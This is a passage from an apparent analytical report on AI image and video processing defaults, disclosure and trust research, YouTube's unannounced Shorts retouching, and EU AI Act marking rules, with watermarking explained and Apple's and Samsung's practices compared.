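The organ donation experiment undermines this inference. The 42% and the 82% can't both be the share of people who wanted to donate. If the groups were alike, about 42 of every 82 people who stayed donors under the opt-out rule would have signed up anyway, and the other 40 were donors only because of the default. Staying with the default was therefore very weak evidence of what any one person wanted, even though everyone had read the question.

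Changing a default is much stronger evidence of what a person wants than leaving it in place. The 18% who declined under the opt-out rule had read the question and acted against the default, as had the 42% who signed up under the opt-in rule. A company that wants to know what its users want should give these active choices more weight than inaction. Similarly, European data protection law does not count silence, inactivity or pre-ticked boxes as consent to the use of personal data.

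Defenders of opt-out features can reply that someone has to choose a default. Johnson and Goldstein made this point about organ donation, where the law must treat a person who has said nothing as either a donor or a non-donor. The argument is even stronger for cameras, which can't avoid processing altogether. An opt-in default is also a decision on people's behalf, and in the experiment the opt-in rule left many willing donors off the register.

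A default is unavoidable, but that doesn't make every default acceptable. The company still has to justify the one it picks, and it can't do so by pointing to the people who didn't change it.

A manufacturer could justify a default by showing a random sample of owners the same photographs with and without a certain kind of processing, explaining the difference, and making them choose. If 79% preferred the processed version, the same share as in the group without a default, turning it on would suit most people. A large majority would probably choose noise removal. Owners might accept generated detail in landscapes but not on licence plates.

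Asking everybody to choose is another option, but it has drawbacks. When Virginia required people to decide about organ donation, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. Frequent questions are also a nuisance. In October 2026 WhatsApp users began to see a pop-up offering to "Restyle with AI" when they shared a photograph, and gen-ai.news' *No, I Don’t Want to Restyle My Photo With AI* (2026) describes the irritation of people who only wanted to send the picture. The pop-up respects their choice, since it changes nothing without their agreement, but a button in the editing menu would do the same without interrupting anyone.

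Majority preference isn't always enough to justify a default, because the two possible mistakes can do very different amounts of harm. Some people may miss a sharper picture until they find the setting if a useful feature starts switched off, whereas a harmful feature that starts switched on may lead somebody to rely on a wrong number or send a message they didn't mean, and turning it off later won't undo that. The case for opt-in is strongest where a change can alter meaning and the user can't easily reverse it. It is also strong where the default exposes other people, as with Muse Image's tagging feature. Most Meta AI users might have voted to keep it, but they could not consent for the people in the photographs.

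## Does telling people about AI changes keep their trust?

A company that picks a default for its users can tell them what the default does, but telling them may reduce their trust. In experiments, people usually trust someone less after that person admits to using AI, and less still if somebody else reveals it. In 2025, YouTube said nothing about its processing of short videos until users noticed.

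### YouTube's unannounced retouching

From about June 2025, some viewers of Shorts, YouTube's short videos, noticed faces and hair that looked too clean and neat to be real, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025). YouTube was running software on some videos after they were uploaded to sharpen the picture and remove noise, without telling their creators or viewers.

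YouTube confirmed this only in August, after two musicians described changes to their own videos. Rick Beato, who has more than five million subscribers, said his hair looked strange and "it almost looked like I was wearing makeup", as quoted in Ynetnews' *YouTube secretly tests AI video retouching without creators’ consent*. Rhett Shull, a guitarist with about 750,000 subscribers, published a video about the changes, which had also affected the comedy duo Rhett & Link. According to Ynetnews, shirt folds were sharper, skin was smoother and ears were slightly altered, but most viewers would probably have missed the changes.

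Mr. Bravo, an artist, runs his videos through an old video recorder to give them the grainy, washed-out look of the 1980s. That look was the point of the work, but the processing removed it, because software that removes noise can't distinguish deliberate grain from a fault. The Atlantic's *YouTube’s Sneaky AI ‘Experiment’* (2025) reports his complaint that the videos now looked "completely different to what was originally uploaded".

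Shull's main worry was that viewers would think he had used AI to make his videos, that somebody had deepfaked him, or that he was cutting corners. Viewers can't tell who altered a video, so they are likely to blame the person whose name is on it, just as readers of Apple's false alerts might have blamed the BBC.

A concert video by Will Smith suggests that Shull was right to worry. *Will Smith's concert crowds are real, but AI is blurring the lines* (Dan, 2025) quotes the writer Andy Baio, who concluded that the performances and audiences in the video were real. But Smith's team had used AI to animate several photographs of the crowd, and YouTube's processing then made the whole montage look worse. Boing Boing's *AI whether you ask for it or not just ask Will Smith* (2025) quotes Baio as saying that virtually all the commenters believed the footage and the fans were fake. Because Smith's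 team had also used AI, it is impossible to say how much of the suspicion YouTube caused.

Beato was more relaxed about it. He said YouTube was always experimenting and had changed his life, and that he had nothing bad to say about the company.

### Machine learning or generative AI?

YouTube's reply was mostly about terminology. According to Social Media Today, Rene Ritchie, YouTube's liaison to video-makers, said the company was testing "traditional machine learning technology to unblur, denoise, and improve clarity", and compared this to what a modern phone does while recording. A spokesperson, Allison Toh, told The Atlantic that the enhancements "are not done with generative AI". Ritchie later said that "GenAI" usually refers to newer technologies such as transformers (a neural network design) and large language models.

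Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, objected that machine learning is a subfield of AI. He is right, but YouTube's denial covered only generative AI. The Atlantic's objection is more relevant. Many video generators use diffusion models, the kind behind the Pixel's generative zoom, and software that enlarges or sharpens existing video can use them too. "Traditional machine learning to denoise" could therefore describe almost anything from a mild filter to a model that adds skin texture missing from the original video.

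The type of network also doesn't show whether software generates detail or only filters a video. Engineers can train a transformer to remove noise conservatively, and they can build a diffusion model without a transformer. YouTube's statements didn't make clear whether its software had added anything that wasn't in the uploads.

Even a complete answer would not have removed Shull's fear, because viewers judge by what they see. If a harmless filter makes skin look like plastic, they will still suspect a fake.

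The comparison with phones also has a weakness, because people can check what their phone recorded and choose another take before they publish, whereas YouTube changed the videos after their makers had approved the final version. A Short filmed on a phone may also be sharpened twice, first by the phone and then by YouTube. Boing Boing's writer had noticed a harsh, overprocessed look on the site and wondered whether YouTube was repeating what uploaders had already done.

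Critics also accused YouTube of a double standard. YouTube requires creators to disclose when they have used AI to edit or generate realistic content, and heise online's *YouTube videos secretly enhanced with AI* contrasts this rule with the company's own secret edits. The charge is only partly fair, because the rules described in YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* apparently exempt "beauty filters or other visual enhancements". A creator who had sharpened their own Short in this way probably wouldn't have had to disclose it. The stronger complaint is that creators, who could choose their own filters, could not refuse YouTube's.

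### The opt-out that followed

On 26 August 2025, Ritchie announced that YouTube was working on an opt-out, as quoted in TechRadar's *YouTube admits it's been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* (2025). Two months later, YouTube openly introduced a larger feature of the same kind. YouTube's *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens* describes it as AI-powered and says it automatically makes higher-resolution versions of videos uploaded below 1080p, the usual standard for high definition. YouTube promised to keep the original files, let creators opt out, and label the new versions "super resolution" in the settings, where viewers could choose the original resolution.

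YouTube handled this change much better than its experiment with Shorts. The company announced it, said it used AI, and let both creators and viewers refuse it.

YouTube's current policy, described in *Video & audio quality enhancements*, is still opt-out. YouTube tells creators that it "may automatically apply" changes to brightness, colour, clarity, sharpness, resolution and sound, though not to every video. To stop this, a channel owner has to open YouTube Studio on a computer, go to the advanced channel settings and uncheck separate boxes for video and sound.

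The boxes affect only future uploads, so a musician who discovers the processing by seeing their own face smoothed in a video can protect the next video but not that one. Viewers can switch off super resolution, but the policy mentions no way for them to switch off sharpening or colour changes, and no label to show that a video has had either. People who read the help page know that their videos might change, but most viewers will never read it.

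### What admitting to AI costs

YouTube might have avoided the row by announcing its experiment at the start, but disclosure can reduce trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, people or firms that disclosed using AI were trusted less than those that did not.

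Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports research in which students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the researchers said that AI had only done the proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its work. It also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often.

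Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed someone's use of AI, for example after running a detector. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) conclude that being open may still be the better policy, because hiding the use of AI and being found out may damage trust more than disclosing it.

In these results, whoever discloses AI use loses trust, but whether the audience loses anything depends on how well the AI does the job. The people who heard nothing about AI may have trusted the professor because they assumed that a person had read their essays. If so, some of that trust rested on a mistake, and students who care who grades them were right to trust the professor less once they knew.

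*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, examines why trust falls. In it, 130 Americans imagined an acquaintance in human resources saying she had begun using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns, which they explained in writing. They called the practice unusual or insincere, or accused her of "taking the easy route". The questions nearly supplied these answers, since one defined the moral side of the matter as doing the right thing and being "sincere". A separate experiment tested the explanation more directly. Disclosure made the behaviour seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed and less authentic, and this lowered trust.

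If that is correct, the penalty should shrink as using AI becomes ordinary, though Schilke and Reimann say it is still unclear whether it will. The penalty may also be smaller for silent processing, because nobody expects a guitarist to remove video noise by hand, whereas a professor who lets software grade essays has handed over part of the job. But admitting to AI proofreading also lowered trust, even though proofreading is a minor use of AI. None of these experiments tested Shull's situation, in which a company alters someone's work and the person has to explain it.

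### How much should a notice say?

How much detail a notice gives can matter as much as whether there is one. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, had 40 people read short news articles that ChatGPT had either edited lightly or largely written. Everyone first read articles with no notice about AI and then, in later sessions, articles with either a one-line or a detailed notice at the top. The detailed notices listed the tasks AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

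The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and asked whether readers would subscribe to the fictional outlet. Readers could also spend a token to see the source of each article. Because readers believed their tokens were limited, spending one suggested they really wanted to check.

Detailed notices lowered trust and subscriptions, while one-line notices lowered neither. Both kinds led readers to check more sources, and the detailed ones had the larger effect. Yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed notices. Most of those who preferred the one-line notices wanted to be able to open the details if they were curious.

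The study is small, and its short and long notices differed in more than length. For lightly edited articles, the short notice said that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process", while the long notice said that AI had helped with structure, language and checking facts. Readers may have reacted to learning how much the AI had done rather than to the length of the notice, in which case the short notice kept their trust because it was vague.

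*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) points out a drawback of short notices. Readers learn that AI was involved but not how, so they scan the text for signs of it. The extra checking can still be useful, because someone who opens the source of an AI-edited article may catch an error. Interviews in the study by Prajod and colleagues suggested that people often checked simply because the topic interested them. For a condensed news alert, a notice that sends readers to the original serves its purpose, even if they end up trusting the summary less.

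Larger experiments on text have had mixed results, perhaps because many used volunteers who differed from study to study. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) avoided this problem by using a random sample of UK adults. Half saw an article labelled as AI-generated, and half saw the same article without a label. The label made people think the article was less accurate but had little other effect.

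### When a label changes belief in everything else

Labeling some pictures can also change how people judge unlabeled ones. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 mock social media posts to 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union. Each post made a claim and illustrated it with a picture. Half of the claims were true and half were false. In each group, half of the pictures were AI-generated and the rest were made by people.

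A control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture and on no others. For a third group, one in three labels was in the wrong place, so some AI pictures had no label and some human-made pictures had one. Everyone then judged whether each claim was true.

The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group.

| Post | Effect of using labels |
|---|---|
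| False claim, AI picture | Fewer people believed it |
| True claim, AI picture | Fewer people believed it |
| False claim, human-made picture | More people believed it |
| True claim, human-made picture | No clear change |

Lawmakers want only the first of these effects, and it was small. People correctly rejected 84.9% of the false claims when the AI picture had a label, and 82.1% when it did not.

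The other effects suggest that people used the label, which described how a picture was made, as a shortcut for judging whether the claim was true. They took a label as a sign that the claim was false and the absence of one as a sign that it was true. A real photograph with a false caption therefore gained credibility because the platform had labeled other pictures.

To see whether labels helped overall, the researchers calculated each person's sensitivity, a measure of how well they told true claims from false ones. Sensitivity is *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*), where *H* is the share of true claims the person believes and *F* is the share of false claims they believe. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person scores zero if they believe true and false claims equally often.

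Participants' average score for telling true claims from false ones was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. They also tended to reject claims of every kind. Given that tendency, a score of 0.47 corresponds to believing about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, and 0.41 corresponds to about 40% and 25%. People therefore did very slightly worse with labels, but the difference was barely statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that labels didn't help overall than that they did harm.

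The researchers couldn't find enough true posts with AI pictures, so they took false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. A picture designed to support a lie may look suspicious under any caption. But the control group saw the same posts, so this alone can't explain why labels lowered belief in them.

Psychologists had already found a similar problem, the implied truth effect, with fact-checking warnings. When only some items carry a warning, people assume that the rest have passed a check. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. However, Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with AI labels on headlines found no effect on unlabelled ones.

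About 76% of participants still wanted the labels on real platforms, but they often wrongly suspected that labels were missing or misapplied. In the group where every label was correct, 67% said they had seen AI pictures without a label, and 49% said they had seen human-made pictures with one.

The most worrying result for silent processing is that unlabelled content gained credibility. If a platform labels fully generated pictures but not video that its own software has sharpened, viewers may assume the sharpened video is unaltered.

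### Meta's "Made with AI" label

A platform could avoid that problem by labelling every use of AI, but a label that covers too much creates another. In 2024, Meta's first label for AI images, "Made with AI", appeared on photographs that people had taken with a camera and lightly retouched. Users complained that Meta had falsely flagged their pictures, and the company hurriedly changed the wording to "AI Info", as Höltervennhoff and colleagues recount.

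The first wording described the whole picture. Readers tend to take such labels literally. In the earlier experiment with headlines, people who saw an AI label assumed that a machine had written the entire text. A photographer who had used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust therefore looked like someone who had generated the scene from a prompt.

Meta's "AI Info" label is harder to call false because it is so vague. It could mean that software generated the whole image or only cleaned up one corner, and viewers can't tell which without looking further. The change removed the insult to photographers but didn't make the label itself more informative.

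A finer label is hard to design. Before their main experiment, Höltervennhoff and colleagues discussed labels with 18 people in small groups. A few thought that minor edits such as filters needed no label, since people had used ordinary filters for years without one. Others wanted a label on every AI edit, because even a subtle edit can change what a picture means. Some suggested separate labels such as "enhanced with AI" and "edited with AI", though one participant wondered whether that would make the system too complex.

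Phones make the problem worse because nearly every phone photograph passes through some trained software, so a label for any use of AI would appear on almost all of them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* summarises an older experiment in which participants read Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. They trusted profiles described as AI-written less only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written ones. This suggests that labelling every photograph might not reduce trust, but it would give viewers no way to tell a brightened sky from an invented face.

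### When does silence pay?

If disclosure lowers trust and discovery lowers it more, a company has to weigh a small, certain loss against a larger, uncertain one. Suppose it loses *d* by disclosing and *e* if exposed, and the chance of exposure is *p*. By staying silent it loses *pe* on average, which is less than *d* whenever *p* is smaller than *d*/*e*. If disclosure lowered trust by 16% and exposure lowered it by 24% (an invented figure), the company would lose less trust on average by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure was below two in three.

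A job applicant who quietly uses AI for a cover letter may well stay below that threshold, but a large platform that makes a visible change will not. If each viewer has one chance in 100,000 of spotting the change and proving it, the chance that at least one of a million viewers will do so is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or more than 99.99%. Other people must also listen, which explains why viewers complained about Shorts for about two months before well-known musicians forced an answer.

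The same reasoning gives a company little reason to disclose changes that nobody can see. Almost no one will notice a wrong character on an enhanced licence plate, so the company risks almost nothing by staying silent. Left to themselves, companies would therefore tend to disclose processing that users could have spotted anyway, but not the processing users most need to hear about. Schilke and Reimann warn of the same tendency among employees, because penalizing honesty can "incentivize concealment".

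Companies also bear only part of the harm when people lose trust. When viewers are suspicious of a sharpened Short, they lose some trust in Shull too, and YouTube has no reason to take full account of that loss unless creators complain or leave.

Between silence and disclosure, companies can publish a notice that few people will read. YouTube's help page says that enhancements "may" happen, and Xerox put its warning about altered characters in a long manual. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* similarly warns that readers of news sites may take the mere presence of a disclosure as proof of openness, and that such notices could then work as dark patterns, or designs that steer people against their own interests.

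If every company had to disclose AI changes, companies would have less reason to stay silent, because an honest company would no longer stand out from silent competitors. Legislators in several places have begun to require labels on AI content, but those labels may not help people.

### What a useful notice would say

A notice is most useful when it describes the change. Koskie recounts that in 2024 the Australian broadcaster Nine News published an AI-altered photograph of the politician Georgie Purcell that showed her midriff bare, though it was covered in the original. Viewers weren't told about the edit. They could have learned that the bare skin was false from a label such as "AI changed the clothing in this picture", but not from "Edited with AI", though that would also have been true.

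Research on labels supports this distinction. In its review of earlier studies, *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) separates labels that describe how content was made from labels that warn it might mislead. Both kinds made people less likely to believe misleading posts. But labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, and warnings about harm were better at discouraging them from sharing misinformation. People also responded better to an AI-generated news image when the outlet said it used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it did so to save money.

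Some readers in the study by Prajod and colleagues wanted a one-line notice with the details a tap away, which is also a sensible idea. Apple's news summaries already work roughly like this. For an enlarged photograph, a device could display a line stating that software had generated the fine detail, and show which parts when the user taps it. People in a hurry would lose very little time, and anyone about to rely on a name or a number could check it.

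The notice also has to reach the person who can act on it. For Shorts, this meant telling the uploader before publication. YouTube could have shown Beato the sharpened version beside his original and asked which one to publish. He might have been happy with the sharpened one, given how he spoke about the company afterwards. Shull could have refused it, and would not have had to explain to his audience why he looked like a fake.

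## Which AI changes must be marked, and which are exempt?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark content that their AI systems generate or substantially alter. The rule, Article 50(2), covers pictures, video, sound and text, but it exempts most of what a phone camera does automatically.

### Who must mark what

The duty falls on the provider, which is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company can be a provider wherever it is based and whether or not it charges for the system. Apple advertises its AI photo-editing tools on its Irish website, so Apple is the provider of those tools, not the iPhone owner who edits a photo with them.

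The provider must put a machine-readable mark on the output, meaning one that software can find and extract without human help. It must also make available a detector whose results people can read.

A different rule, Article 50(4), covers visible labels. It requires organisations and professionals that use AI systems to tell viewers about deep fakes, the Act's term for AI-generated or AI-altered pictures, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. An invisible mark is not enough. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything.

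Since Article 50(2) accepts invisible marks, a company can obey it and still alter content silently. In principle, the information must reach people by the time they first see the content, but for machine-readable marks the Commission counts this as the moment when someone decides to check the content and opens the detector, which people who suspect nothing never do. The Commission is stricter about notices meant to be seen directly. It rejects any that appear only in a manual or under layers of menus, which is where Xerox put its warnings about altered characters.

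Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August had to comply immediately. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of older generative systems until 2 December 2026 to add marks and detection, so the duty now applies to both old and new systems. Nobody has to mark content from before August.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, although this is hard when the change is invisible.

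### Are the guidelines in force?

The European Commission wrote the guidelines to explain how it interprets these rules, but their formal status is unclear. On 20 July 2026 it approved only the content of a draft. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the Commission would formally adopt the guidelines once every language version was ready, and that they would apply only from then.

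The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), offered the text in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, all but Romanian, when last updated on 5 November. The page describes the guidelines as adopted but gives no date other than 20 July, so it is unclear from the page whether they have been formally adopted.

This makes little practical difference, because Article 50 applies with or without the guidelines. They are not binding even after adoption, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

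Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, which came out on 10 June 2026. If the Commission judges a code adequate, the authorities will mainly check whether its signatories keep to it, and may count compliance in their favour when setting a fine. Other companies have to show that their own methods work, for example by comparing them with the code's.

### How the marks work

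Phone makers mainly use two kinds of mark, one stored alongside the picture and one inside it.

Metadata is information that a file carries in addition to its content. Content Credentials, a standard also known as C2PA, are signed metadata that record where a file came from and how software has edited it. The software calculates a hash, a short code that depends on all the picture data, then signs the hash and the editing record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has changed a pixel or the record.

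The signature protects the record against forgery but not against deletion. Anyone can strip the metadata from a file, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. The resulting image looks like any other picture without credentials. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks on uploaded content, but the AI Act does not require this of platforms that only pass the content on.

A watermark is harder to remove than metadata because it is part of the picture. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. According to Android Authority, deleting the metadata doesn't affect the watermark, and a detector can still find it after someone has cropped the picture, applied a filter or changed the colours.

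SynthID uses trained networks, but a simpler scheme shows how a watermark can survive cropping. Software raises or lowers the brightness of every pixel by one step out of 256, following a secret random pattern of +1s and −1s. The detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the difference by the pattern's value at that pixel, and adds up the results.

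In a picture of N pixels, the watermark adds N to the total. The scene adds positive and negative amounts that mostly cancel, leaving a random total of typical size σ√N, where σ is how much the brightness typically varies. The watermark's contribution is therefore √N/σ times as large as the scene's.

If σ is 50, a picture of a million pixels gives a factor of 20, which would practically never happen by chance. Cropping it to a quarter of its area leaves a factor of 10, which is still unmistakable if the detector can line up the pattern. But a patch of 100 by 100 pixels gives a factor of only 2, and a detector that accepted scores that low would wrongly flag about one unmarked patch in 40.

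*We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (Google, 2025) says that some edits, such as a new colour for a small flower in the background, can be too small for SynthID to mark and detect. This may be because small edits are hard to mark if the software watermarks only the parts it has changed.

### What the exceptions cover

Article 50(2) has an exception for police work and two that matter for consumer devices. One covers AI that assists with standard editing, which the Commission defines as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. The other covers AI that does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Both depend on whether the change affects the content's meaning, style or intent. The exceptions apply to each output separately, so a program that can generate whole pictures doesn't have to mark a picture it has only brightened.

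The guidelines give long lists of examples. The table uses them to sort features that phones and computers already have.

| Change | Does it run unasked? | Does it need a mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing noise from a picture or recording | Yes | No |
| Sharpening, lightening or correcting colour | Yes | No, unless an extreme change alters the meaning |
| Filling in pixels for clarity | Yes, at long zoom on some phones | No, if the meaning stays the same |
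| Correcting spelling and grammar | Often | No |
| Translating text | Sometimes | No |
| Ranking alerts without rewriting them | Yes, on some phones | No |
| Summarising text | Often | Yes, but very short summaries are a hard case |
| Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | Rarely | Yes |
| Blending frames so that people appear differently | Yes, on some phones | Yes |
| Substantially changing a face | Sometimes | Yes |
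| Adding or removing people or objects | Rarely | Yes, if it changes the meaning |

Some exemptions are surprisingly generous. Software that colours a black-and-white photograph has to guess whether a dress was red or green, yet the Commission treats this as a minor alteration. It also exempts translation without requiring it to be accurate, even though translation replaces every word. Summaries must be marked, but a bad translation can reverse the meaning of a sentence just as a bad summary can.

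### A zoom that changes a letter

In experiments by Masud and colleagues, AI enhancement turned "mail" into "mall". If a phone's zoom changes a word on a sign in the same way, it isn't obvious whether the picture must be marked.

A manufacturer could argue that the zoom is exempt because it exists to make distant things clearer, and the guidelines exempt both sharpening and pixel filling for "enhanced clarity". On this view, a wrong letter in the zoomed image is a fault in standard editing, like a spelling checker picking the wrong word.

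But standard editing must not generate new content, and Google describes the Pixel's zoom as filling in missing information. The new letter also changes the word on the sign and therefore its meaning. So the case for marking the image is stronger, at least when a generative model supplies the detail.

The Commission wants providers to assess each case separately, but a phone can't do that for zoomed pictures. If the software could identify the right letter, it would have drawn it, so the phone can't mark only the pictures with wrong letters. The manufacturer has to make one decision for the whole feature. Google records the use of AI in the metadata of its zoomed pictures, which seems the right choice, although the metadata doesn't show which letters may be wrong.

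A manufacturer could test milder AI sharpening by photographing signs with known text and counting how many letters the software changes. An error rate of one letter in a million would fit the idea of standard editing, but one in fifty would not. The guidelines set no limit on these errors, so each company has to choose its own.

### A summary two words long

The guidelines list AI-generated summaries among the changes that need a mark, but they exempt some very short outputs, including single words, image captions and button labels. Some summaries are just as short, such as the false "Netanyahu arrested" that an iPhone displayed in 2024.

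The Commission's reason for exempting short outputs suggests that the exemption shouldn't cover news. It presents short outputs as an example of content that has nothing to do with preventing deception, because people can't perceive it or aren't meant to interpret it, verify it or act on it. People are meant to interpret news alerts. But they interpret image captions too, so the Commission's examples don't fit its reason very well, and a company could reasonably argue that length alone determines whether an output is exempt.

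Exempting short text also makes practical sense because it has too few words to carry a watermark. One common method randomly divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word and makes the model favour one of them. Ordinary text takes about half its words from the favoured halves, while watermarked text might take three-quarters.

After n words, watermarked text has about 0.25n more favoured words than ordinary text. The standard deviation for ordinary text is about 0.5√n words, so the surplus is about 0.5√n standard deviations. At 64 words that is four standard deviations, which ordinary text would reach about once in 30,000 tries. At two words the method is useless, because a detector that flagged every phrase with both words from the favoured halves would wrongly flag a quarter of human-written phrases.

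A phone doesn't have to embed the mark in the text, though. It could attach metadata to the notification, and Apple's news summaries already carry the visible line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". The visible line is better here than any machine-readable mark, because the false alerts of 2024 spread as screenshots, which would have kept the line but lost the metadata.

Newspapers face a different rule under Article 50(4). A newspaper that publishes an AI-written summary of an article on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless an editor has reviewed the summary and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. When a phone summarizes the newspaper's alert, no editor reviews the summary.

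### What Apple marks

Apple began adding SynthID watermarks with iOS 27.2, and to its other devices with the matching updates. KBY Technologies' *iOS 27.2 Invisible AI Watermark in Photos* lists the five tools that Apple names on its support page:

- Clean Up removes unwanted things from a photograph and fills the gap.
- Extend adds scenery beyond the edges.
- Spatial Reframing simulates a different camera position and generates what the camera would have seen from there. It works on any photograph, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 gets new AI photo editing tools*.
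- Image Playground makes pictures from a description. In iOS 27 these can look like photographs for the first time, according to MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* (2026).
- Image Wand turns a rough sketch into a finished picture.

Apple also limits its editing tools. According to *Apple’s Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, Clean Up won't remove the main subject, the tools don't alter the main subject's face, and Extend can enlarge a picture only once, by 25%. If that means 25% more area, a fifth of the finished picture is AI-generated.

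A person can check a picture for a watermark by uploading it to synthid.com, Google's detector, which opened to users worldwide on 7 October 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). The site requires an account with Apple, Google or ChatGPT. WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) reports that Apple's Photos app has no detector of its own. However, KBY Technologies cites a Macworld report that the app's information panel shows when AI has edited a picture.

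Anyone who wants to check a family photograph for the watermark itself must therefore send it to Google. The Commission allows this for now, but wants companies to move to shared detectors that protect privacy and run on the user's own device.

A positive result from the detector reveals very little. Suppose someone uses Spatial Reframing to shift the viewpoint of a street photograph, and the tool, unasked, fills the new edge with a pedestrian who was never there. The guidelines require a mark if adding a person changes the picture's meaning, and Apple's watermark would be there. But the detector can't show which part AI added. WinFuture points out that it can't even distinguish an altered photograph from a fully generated picture.

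Reports disagree about whether Apple marks small edits. KBY Technologies says that removing a bin from a beach photograph is enough to get the picture marked. WinFuture reports that Clean Up marks larger changes but not small retouches. If WinFuture is right and Apple goes by size, the rule will sometimes miss important changes, because erasing the word "not" from a sign changes a picture's meaning more than erasing a large bush.

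Apple probably goes further than the EU requires with Extend. The guidelines exempt pixel filling that adapts a picture to a new shape, which is often what Extend does.

It is harder to judge whether Apple acted in time. Clean Up was released before August 2026, so Apple had until December to mark its output. But Extend and Spatial Reframing were new in iOS 27, which came out in September. The watermark arrived only with iOS 27.2, which Christoffel (2026) dates to the last week of October in *iOS 27.2 just upgraded Apple Photos in two ways, here’s what’s new*. Unless the new tools count as part of an older system, Apple had to mark their pictures from the day of release. It may have done so in some other way. WinFuture says Apple also uses Content Credentials, but not since when.

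An ordinary iPhone photograph gets no watermark, and neither does a picture edited before the update unless the owner edits it again. The detector reports that it cannot verify these pictures. It reports the same for pictures from AI services that don't use SynthID, so this result is not evidence that a photograph is real.

It isn't always clear which services use SynthID. WinFuture lists OpenAI among the companies that do, but KBY Technologies, citing Macworld, gives a ChatGPT picture as an example of an image the detector can't verify. The difference could be because the picture was older or had lost its watermark.

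### Samsung's visible label

Samsung puts the words "AI-generated content" on pictures edited with its Galaxy AI tools. Viewers can see this label without a detector, but the picture's owner can crop it off.

*Samsung could let you turn off the AI watermark on edited photos* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a setting in the code of a test version of One UI 9.5, Samsung's phone software. The setting would let owners turn off the AI label on edited photos after reading a warning that they are responsible for obeying any laws that require AI content to be labelled. Features in test code don't always reach the public. California and China have labelling laws of their own, so the owner of a phone sold worldwide may find it hard to know which laws apply.

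In the EU, such a switch would fit the way the Act divides responsibility. Samsung would still have to add a machine-readable mark, and a newspaper or advertiser that used the phone to make a deep fake would have to label it visibly, but a private owner would have no obligation.

Samsung also adds Content Credentials to pictures from some of its AI tools, and Gangwar and AssembleDebug expect these to remain when the visible label is off. But the credentials are metadata, which is easy to remove. If the owner turned off the label and an app then stripped the metadata, viewers would have no sign that AI had changed the picture.

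### Does marking miss what nobody asked for?

The five tools whose output Apple marks run only when the user starts them. The camera's own processing runs on every picture, and Apple adds no watermark for it, however much merging, smoothing and sharpening the phone has done. This might suggest that marking covers only the edits people ask for.

That describes Apple's watermark on pictures, but not quite the law, which depends on whether the AI changes the meaning. A translation or grammar check needs no mark, even though the user asked for the change. Message summaries need one even when the phone writes them without being asked. A group photograph that a Pixel has blended from several frames most likely needs one too, because the guidelines list composite pictures that change how people appear.

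The exempt list includes noise removal, colour correction, lightening and sharpening, which together make up much of what an image signal processor does. Exempting them is mostly sensible, since a mark on nearly every phone photograph would be little use.

The weakness is that a company has to decide in advance, by type of processing, that a change will not affect the meaning. The exempt list also includes "technical compression", which is how the Xerox scanners came to replace sixes with eights. The scanners used no AI, so the Act would not have applied to them. But if an AI compressor made the same mistake today, its maker would probably consider it exempt until someone compared the numbers with the paper original.

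## Can the user get the unprocessed original back?

People could prove that the Xerox scanners had changed numbers because they still had the paper originals. A phone photograph rarely has an unprocessed original, because the phone turns the sensor's readings into a finished picture within seconds and then usually deletes the readings. The owner can undo later edits, but seldom the processing the phone did while taking the picture.

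### Three meanings of "undo"

People use the word "undo" for three different things:

1. Turning a feature off prevents future changes but leaves past ones in place, as with YouTube's enhancement boxes.
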